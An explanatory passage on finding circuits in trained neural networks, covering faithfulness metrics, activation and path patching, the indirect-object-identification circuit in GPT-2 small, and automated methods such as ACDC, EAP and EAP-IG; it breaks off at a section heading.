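# Finding circuits in trained neural networks, and how sure we can be of what they do

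## What a circuit is and what is claimed when one is found

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that, according to the researchers who identify it, carries out one behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, adding two numbers, or completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by working out what its internal parts compute. The people who built the network cannot simply supply this explanation, because they did not design the procedures that its weights implement. They chose an architecture and a training method, and training then adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights.

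*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. Locating a circuit is mostly the first step. A researcher may know which dozen parts matter for a behaviour and still be wrong about what those parts compute.

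### The network as a graph

A network computes its output through a long sequence of arithmetic operations, which we can draw as a graph. The nodes are the network's components, and an edge runs from component a to component b wherever a's output feeds directly into b. Edges run only from earlier computations to later ones. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them.

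Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which all the layers communicate.

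Two kinds of component read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between positions, for example from the position of "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce the next word. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector there through a layer of simple units called neurons. If we leave aside a rescaling step, the vector that component b reads is

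x_b = e + Σ o_a

where e is the token's initial vector and the sum runs over the outputs o_a of all earlier components. A head in layer 2 can therefore feed a head in layer 9 directly, and an experimenter can alter the connection from a to b alone by changing one term in b's sum. The graph gets large quickly. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 on which much of this research relies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, hence 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Counting one edge for every pair in which one component can read the other's output gives more than 11,000 edges.

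Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models, which have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if each node is a head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each MLP neuron is a separate node. Other researchers use learned features, which are patterns of activity that an auxiliary model has learned to pick out, as nodes.

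### Where the idea came from

The programme began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, often just one neuron, that responds to something describable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

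"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" supports its claim about circuits largely by reading weights. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. The paper gives seven lines of evidence for neurons that detect curves. In one, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their own understanding, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. The evidence for universality is only anecdotal, mainly low-level features that recur in several vision networks. The paper also reports a problem that persists today, which is that some neurons respond to unrelated things, in one case cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection represents 25 pairs of meanings.

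Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, but only to toy ones with at most two layers. They left out MLP blocks because they had had much less success in understanding them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then traced how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in a sentence. They used whole attention heads as nodes, a coarser unit than the features used in the 2020 work. They also relied on a different kind of evidence, chiefly interventions in which they disabled or replaced parts of the network and measured the change in its output.

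*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) classifies circuit analysis as post-hoc interpretability, meaning that it studies a network after training. The network was trained to predict text, not to have readable parts, so a behaviour may not be confined to one small region, and a component may have more than one function.

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss, and the circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark needed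 only 12 nodes and 9 edges. However, sparse models are less efficient than ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading systems, and have only preliminary results on using them to explain ordinary models. In the networks that people actually use, researchers still have to look for circuits after training.

### Task, metric and counterfactual prompt

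The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". The task is to name the recipient, and researchers specify it with a dataset of sentences that have the same form but different names, places and objects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task in this research has no formal specification apart from such a dataset.

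The behaviour also has to be measured as a number. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The usual behaviour metric, m, is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John", averaged over the dataset. On a single sentence, m = 3.5 means that the model gives "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John", since e^3.5 ≈ 33. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the probability went to other words, which m ignores. A circuit selected using m may therefore explain the choice between the two names without explaining why the model predicts a name at all.

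A counterfactual prompt is a version of the sentence changed so that the original answer is no longer right. Different changes isolate different information, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate with a series of variants. Applied to the apple sentence, their scheme gives:

| Names in the changed sentence | Right answer | What differs from the original |
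|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | who the recipient is, and where that name stands |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | who the recipient is, but not where that name stands |
| Mary and John … Alice gave | no single one | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | no single one | all the names, and whether any occurs twice |

Comparing the original and changed prompts can reveal only components that respond to a difference between them. Comparing the apple sentence with the first variant, for example, can reveal components that track who gives and who receives, but not components that register that the text is English. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, that the counterfactual (changed) prompt largely defines the task, and that the metric helps define it too.

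### Ablation and faithfulness

To test a circuit, researchers keep it running and disable the rest of the network. They replace the outputs of the other components rather than deleting them, because later components still need input. This is called ablation, and its results depend on what replaces the original outputs.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head adds roughly the same vector whatever the sentence, later components may rely on that constant, and removing it would then do damage unrelated to Mary or John. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and turned to mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and preserves what is constant, so the choice of set matters. They averaged over sentences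 with three unrelated names, like the last variant in the table. Averaging over ordinary sentences of the task would have preserved a useful clue common to all of them, that one name occurs twice.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, usually the counterfactual one, so the replacement is a signal that the network really produces. Activation patching is the general term for copying an internal signal from one run into another. All three replacements work on nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes its contribution to every later component, while ablating an edge changes the node's contribution to only one.

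Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both define it as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

where m(G) is the metric for the full model G, m(C) is the metric when only the circuit C remains intact, and m(empty) is the metric when everything is ablated. Suppose m(G) = 3.5, m(empty) = 0.5 and m(C) = 3.05. Then f = 2.55 / 3 = 0.85, and the circuit recovers 85% of the difference between the disabled model and the intact one. Subtracting m(empty) gives zero a meaning: a circuit with f = 0 does no better than no circuit. Without the subtraction the same numbers would give 3.05 / 3.5, or 0.87.

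The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens if the circuit omits components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has such heads for the task in the apple sentence. If m(C) were 4.1 in the example, f would be 1.2. Whether that is better than 1 depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues distinguish finding components that help performance, where a higher score is better, from accounting for everything the model does on the task, where the target is exactly 1. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the empty one. Rai and colleagues measured −0.17 when they took a circuit found on addition problems and tested it on prompts about which object is in which box.

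### What "this circuit does X" can mean

Someone who reports that a circuit completes the apple sentence may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most modest is that the circuit reproduces the behaviour. Faithfulness measures this, for a given dataset, metric and kind of ablation.

A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses or include irrelevant ones, so saying that it does neither is a further claim. The entire network is perfectly faithful and omits nothing, but it is useless as an explanation. If a model has two identical chains of components, and either is enough to find the right name, then one chain alone is faithful even though the model uses both. Wang and colleagues use this case to argue for two more criteria, completeness (the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality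 (it contains nothing irrelevant). Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a set of components is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest such set.

Either of the two chains would pass a test of faithfulness, so passing the test does not establish that a circuit is the only one. Speaking of *the* circuit would require identifiability, which means that the accepted criteria single out exactly one explanation.

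A circuit may also fail on inputs unlike those used to find it. For example, a circuit found on sentences with two people may fail on sentences with three. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching supports no conclusion about behaviour outside the prompts used. Li and Subramani also ask whether the same components recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether they differ from the components that matter for unrelated tasks (specificity). The standard tests, running the circuit alone and removing it from the model, leave both questions open.

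The most ambitious claim is that the circuit computes a stated algorithm. For the apple sentence, Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm with three steps: identify the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. A circuit can be perfectly faithful while a description like this is false. Suppose every sentence in a dataset names the recipient first, as the apple sentence does. A researcher finds a circuit with f = 1 and reports that it discards the repeated name, but both the model and the circuit actually copy whichever name comes first. Both rules give "Mary" for the apple sentence and the right name for every other sentence in the dataset, so comparing outputs on that dataset cannot expose the error. Testing the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" can expose it, because discarding the repeated name gives "Mary" and copying the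 first name gives "John". Wang and colleagues' dataset includes both orders, which rules out this particular mistake.

Another mistake, harder to foresee, is to describe a circuit as one algorithm when it contains parts of two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems and box prompts in equal parts and ran a standard search for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as circuits found for each task separately. Those separate circuits did badly on each other's prompts. About 98% of the combined circuit's edges also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. The search had returned parts of both mechanisms as a single faithful subgraph.

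## Finding a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the apple sentence by hand in 2022. They started at GPT-2 small's output and looked for the attention heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small was already an old model, and the paper matters today mainly because later researchers adopted its procedure and used its circuit to test new methods.

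### Patching in two directions

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the network. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt while the researcher stores its internal signals. In the counterfactual run, it processes a changed prompt. In the patched run, it processes one of the two prompts again while the researcher replaces one component's output with its value from the other run. Later components compute as usual from the altered signal, and the researcher measures the change in m.

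Noising puts a counterfactual signal into the clean run. If m falls, the original signal was necessary to maintain the answer. Denoising puts a clean signal into the counterfactual run. If m recovers, that signal alone was sufficient to restore the answer.

The two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose m is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in a counterfactual run where Mary is the giver. Noising a certain head might lower m from 3.5 to 1, while denoising it raises m only from −3.5 to −3. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other still carries the counterfactual signal. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it, so a head with a working substitute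 can look unimportant under noising.

Denoising can also attribute to a late component what earlier components computed. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

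A patch that merely damages the model can also look like a partial recovery, because the counterfactual run strongly favours "John" and the damage can bring the metric m closer to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two names separately.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. A fall in m therefore leaves open whether the head acts on the output directly or supplies another head that does. Path patching separates these cases by changing only what one component sends to a chosen receiver. To measure what head h sends to receiver r, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

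1. They run the model on the clean and counterfactual prompts and store the signals from both.
2. They run the clean prompt again with h at its counterfactual value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and record the input that r would now receive.
3. They run the clean prompt once more, give r the recorded input, let everything after r recompute, and measure m.

Freezing the other heads prevents h from influencing r through them. The MLP blocks between h and r still recompute, so a "direct" effect in this procedure can pass through those blocks. The procedure is a noising test of one connection, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

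Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the residual stream, the output becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Normally, all four x's are the same input. Replacing only x₃ with a counterfactual input tests the path that runs through both layers. To test a larger hypothesis, a researcher gives the clean input to every path that supposedly matters and a counterfactual input to the rest. Any change in the output is an effect not accounted for by the hypothesis.

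Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this localization and define it as finding which parts matter, without considering what they compute. *The Same But Different* (2024) uses path patching to compare models trained in different languages, and likewise notes that the technique alone only identifies important heads. A label such as "this head copies names" needs other evidence.

### The heads that write the answer

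Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, each with two versions that differ in the order of the names. For the counterfactual prompts, they kept the template and substituted three unrelated names. They then patched the path from each head to the output at the last word, "to".

Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero) lowered m sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised m, which means these two heads normally work against the right answer. So far the experiment had shown only where the important heads were.

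At each position, an attention head forms a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. The stronger the match, the more the head attends to that position. Its output is a mixture of the values from those positions, weighted by attention. Researchers can therefore look for evidence to support a label by examining where the head attends and what it copies from there.

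At the word "to", the three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention. The more attention they gave a name, the more their output favoured that name (the correlation was above 0.81 in 500 samples). These observations only suggest that the heads copy names. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name mover heads.

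The two unhelpful heads scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. Later researchers revisited this explanation.

### The heads that steer attention away from "John"

If name movers copy whatever they attend to, the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on where they attend. Earlier heads could affect the name movers' queries and keys, which determine where they attend, or their values, which determine what they copy. Wang and colleagues traced only the effects on queries. They set the values aside because the name movers appeared to copy the input words unchanged, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Both reasons are plausible, but they argued for the second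 without measuring it.

Path patching into the name movers' queries revealed four heads that influence them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four connections together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. This label has better support than one based on attention patterns alone, because the intervention changed what the label describes, which is how much the name movers attend to the subject.

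The next problem was what these heads send. They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their message could amount to "avoid the name John" or to "avoid that earlier position". To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position, or both had changed. For example, swapping "Mary" and the first "John" inverts the position signal but leaves the name signal intact. They measured these values of m:

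| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the table well:

m ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Position counts more than twice as much as the name, and inverting both makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

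This experiment tests function, since it changes what a signal contains and tests a prediction about the result. It also refines the algorithm attributed to the circuit. "Discard any name that occurs twice" suggests that the model tracks names, but the heads mostly point to a position in the sentence. That position seems to be relative, since patching in signals from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two "John"s barely changed m (3.57 against 3.56).

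### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads send information about the position of the first "John", but they attend to the second, so some earlier head must have moved that information there. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with a clear effect, which they grouped by attention pattern.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the apple sentence. This is the pattern of an induction head, a type that Elhage and colleagues had described earlier. When a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B. This depends on a previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went"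 identified two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues also ran the model on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. So the labels also describe what the heads do outside the original task, although attending to an earlier "John" does not show what a head then outputs.

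To address that gap, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the positions had changed. This made m fall at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that fall. The duplicate-token and induction heads evidently supply information about position and hardly any about the name.

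The evidence for other labels is weaker. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 to the circuit, which the paper describes as "fuzzy" duplicate-token or induction heads. Head 5.8 gives less than 0.1 of its attention to the word after the first "John", and head 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences.

Calling a head an "induction head" also explains less than it seems to. In the original account, an induction head helps to predict B as the next token. In the IOI circuit, its output serves as a pointer, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple account of induction in a model with two attention layers. On their scale, an explanation scores 0% if it does no better than assuming that the induction heads do not matter, and 100% if it gives the same loss as the original model on every example. The simple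 account scored 28.2%, so it left out more than two thirds of the effect even in a model this small. Allowing further paths through first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%.

### The finished circuit and its score

The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues found the last group, the backup name movers, when they ablated the three name movers and m fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

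| Group | Heads | Located through their effect on | m of the circuit without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the output | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the name movers' queries | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the S-inhibition heads' values or keys | 0.97 |
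| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the induction heads' keys | 1.31 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the output, once the name movers are ablated | – |

The final column comes from ablations in the paper's appendix, where the intact circuit scores 2.62. Removing the S-inhibition heads almost eliminates the preference for "Mary", while removing the name movers reduces it much less because their backups are still in the circuit.

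Wang and colleagues' main result is that the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's performance. With all heads outside the circuit mean-ablated, m was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. They divided the circuit's value by the full model's, without subtracting the score of an empty circuit. Using the 2.62 in the appendix instead would give only 74%. The number of heads also differs between versions of the paper, and the ICLR abstract gives 28.

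The 87% applies to a set of heads, not to the connections drawn between them. In that test, the circuit's heads could exchange any signals, and every MLP block stayed intact. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, ran a stricter test that kept only the connections in the circuit diagram and replaced the signals on all other paths with signals from sentences about other people. Signals on the drawn paths could still pass through all the MLP blocks along them. The mean of m was 1.85, about 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 2.13, so the drawn connections probably favoured "John" in a fair number of sentences. The evidence for the list of heads is therefore stronger than the evidence for the diagram of how they interact.

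### The choices behind the result

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the procedure used in the IOI paper and several others. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, and then patch repeatedly to remove whatever seems unnecessary. They vary the dataset or the units and repeat until satisfied with the explanation. Interpreting the components is a separate, later task. Researchers have to make choices at almost every step that the data do not settle.

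All 15 templates name two people, then name one of them again as the person who gives or says something to the other. Sentences that also repeat the other person's name produce attention patterns that the analysis did not cover.

The choice of counterfactual prompt also affects what patching finds. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones changes several things at once, so patching reveals any head that responds to at least one of those changes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with narrow changes, which help to show what each component tracks, and saving broad ones for confirming a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues used the broad change throughout their path patching and added narrower ones to learn what a signal contained.

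The choice of metric affects even whether the model appears able to do the task. GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" in nearly all of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI. This is probably because accuracy requires "Mary" to rank above every other token, not just "John", though the prompts may also have differed.

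Wang and colleagues also had to decide when to stop adding heads to the circuit. For the backup name movers, they kept the heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. These eight heads share a label because of when they become important, but they compute different things. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second.

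### What the authors left unexplained

Wang and colleagues said they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or exactly what form the position signal takes. They did not have time to check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. They suspected that the backup heads exist because parts of the model were randomly switched off during training, but had not tested this.

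The largest gap is that the circuit contains no MLP blocks, although the model needs them for the task. Ablating them one at a time did little damage, except that ablating the first reversed the sign of m. Ablating all the blocks except the first together lowered m to −1.1. The paper does not explain what these blocks contribute. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a small set of heads also acted directly on the output, but some attended to neither name.

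### Later circuits found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to a task that relies mainly on MLP blocks. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 32. They measured the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and made counterfactual prompts by changing the starting year to one ending in 01. Working back from the output, they found that the last four MLP blocks mattered most and that a few attention heads supplied them with the starting year. When the circuit received the original input and the rest of the model received the counterfactual, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. Together, these results are evidence that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary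 for the task.

Two of those attention heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads of the IOI circuit. This makes sense, because an induction head at the second "17" would attend to the "32" that follows the first. The heads help to fetch a number in this task and mark the position of a repeated name in the IOI task.

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) traced how a small four-layer transformer completes argument names in Python docstrings. Conmy and colleagues later used this task, along with IOI and Greater-Than, to test an automatic search for circuits. The IOI circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can list its head groups, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore just be remembering it.

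Makou and colleagues describe finding circuits by hand as slow and hard to scale. For each step back through the IOI circuit, researchers had to run a new round of patching over the earlier heads, then design experiments to test what the particular heads they found did. The patching is far easier to automate than these experiments.

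## Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate receivers, up from the roughly 11,000 pairs of components counted earlier. Each edge is either in the circuit or out, so there are about 2^32,000 possible subgraphs, and finding the smallest adequate one is computationally hard in general. Practical methods therefore look for a good subgraph, which may not be the smallest. Some test edges one at a time, some estimate every edge's effect from gradients, and others learn by optimisation which parts to keep.

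### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC usually compares the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(G‖C) = Σ p_G(t) log( p_G(t) / p_C(t) )

Here p_G(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, and p_C(t) is the probability when only the circuit remains intact. D is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The search goes as follows:

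1. Start with the complete graph and store every component's output on the counterfactual prompts.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input, taking each one's incoming edges in turn.
3. Replace the signal on one edge with its counterfactual value, run the model and calculate D.
4. If D has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.

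The remaining edges form the circuit. Suppose τ = 0.01 and D is 0.200. Ablating an edge raises D to 0.206, so ACDC drops that edge. Ablating the next one raises D from 0.206 to 0.230, so ACDC keeps it.

Because ACDC doesn't restore the edges it has removed, the result can depend on the order of the tests. If two chains of components do the same job, removing the first barely raises D, so ACDC drops it. The model then needs the second, so ACDC keeps it, and the circuit shows one chain where the model has two. The threshold only limits the increase in D at each step, so removing 1,000 edges could raise D by almost 1,000τ. The researcher still has to measure how faithful the final circuit is.

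In Conmy and colleagues' headline result, on the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit previously found by hand. Their version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of the connections, and these covered all five types of component in the circuit.

On the IOI task, one ACDC run kept nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed the negative name movers. A run with a much lower threshold kept 443 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads outside the published circuit. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether ACDC included those extra heads by mistake or Wang and colleagues missed them.

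The nine-head run took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, using a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Each test requires running the model again, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

A researcher can also run ACDC with the task's own metric in place of D, but a search that tries to keep the logit difference high may discard components that work against the right answer, because removing them raises it. In an early version that maximised the logit difference on IOI, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, so the circuit could favour the right name less or more strongly than the full model. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed measure they had tried.

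### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from component a to component b the attribution score

s(a→b) = (o′_a − o_a) · ∇_b m

where o_a and o′_a are a's outputs on the clean and counterfactual prompts. The gradient ∇_b m records how much the metric would change per unit of change in each number that b reads. If patching would change a's signal by (−0.5, 0.2) and the gradient at b is (2, 1), the score is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower m by 0.8.

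Component b reads a sum of earlier outputs, and a change in any one term changes the sum by the same amount, so the same gradient at b can be used for every edge into b. One forward pass on the counterfactual prompt gives every o′_a, and one on the clean prompt gives every o_a. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives the gradient at every receiver. After these three passes, each of the 32,000 scores is a simple multiplication of stored numbers. EAP ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones, up to a number the researcher chooses.

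Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC by treating published circuits as correct and measuring how well each method separated the circuits' edges from the rest. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included as the cutoff varies. For a ranking, AUC equals the probability that a random circuit edge ranks above a random edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. EAP had the highest AUC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

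This is odd, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. In the small docstring model, Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching each edge and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP tended to overestimate the effects by about a factor of two. But the AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked, and rough scores can still put the right edges near the top. When Syed and colleagues ran ACDC's slower tests on the edges that EAP had kept, the match with the published docstring circuit improved further.

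### When the gradient misleads

EAP looks at the slope of the metric at one point, the clean run, and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the counterfactual. Suppose a single signal z determines the metric through

m(z) = min(z, 1)

so that m rises with z up to 1 and is flat from there on. Let z be 3 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run. Patching lowers m from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. At z = 3 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and EAP's score is −3 × 0 = 0. It would rank an edge that determines the whole result among the least important.

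We can fix this by averaging the gradient between 0 and 3. Dividing the interval into six equal parts gives the midpoints 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other four, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by −3 gives −1, the true effect.

The same curve can also produce an overestimate. If z is 0.5 in the clean run and 3 in the counterfactual run, m rises by only 0.5, but the gradient at 0.5 is 1, so EAP predicts a rise of 2.5. Syed and colleagues found this shape when they examined the edges whose scores were least accurate.

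Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, built the averaging into EAP. They borrowed it from integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each input word contributes to a prediction, and called the result EAP-IG. With K steps, the score is

s(a→b) = (o′_a − o_a) · (1/K) Σ ∇_b m( x′ + (k/K)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to K

where x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and counterfactual prompts. The model runs on K blends of the two prompts, and the gradient at b is averaged over those runs. Hanna and colleagues used K = 5, which in theory makes EAP-IG about five times as expensive as EAP.

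Five steps do not remove all of the error. In the example above, the EAP-IG formula would sample z at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the score would be −0.6 instead of −1, which is still far better than 0. Real networks have another source of error. EAP-IG blends the input vectors in a straight line, but the signals inside the network may not necessarily move in a straight line, so even a very large number of steps K does not guarantee that the score matches the true effect of patching a single edge.

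Blending also lets researchers use KL divergence. In the clean run, the model's predictions are compared with themselves, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Every gradient is therefore zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. At the blended inputs, the predictions differ from the clean ones, so the gradients can be used to score edges.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task and more faithful on many. Circuits found by actually patching each edge were sometimes more faithful than both.

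Redundancy would remain a problem even if the scores were exact. Two interchangeable chains both score zero, so a method that ranks edges separately may omit both, whereas ACDC would still keep one. Hanna and colleagues similarly say that scoring edges independently may be less accurate than a search such as ACDC, which accounts for earlier removals.

### Learning what to keep

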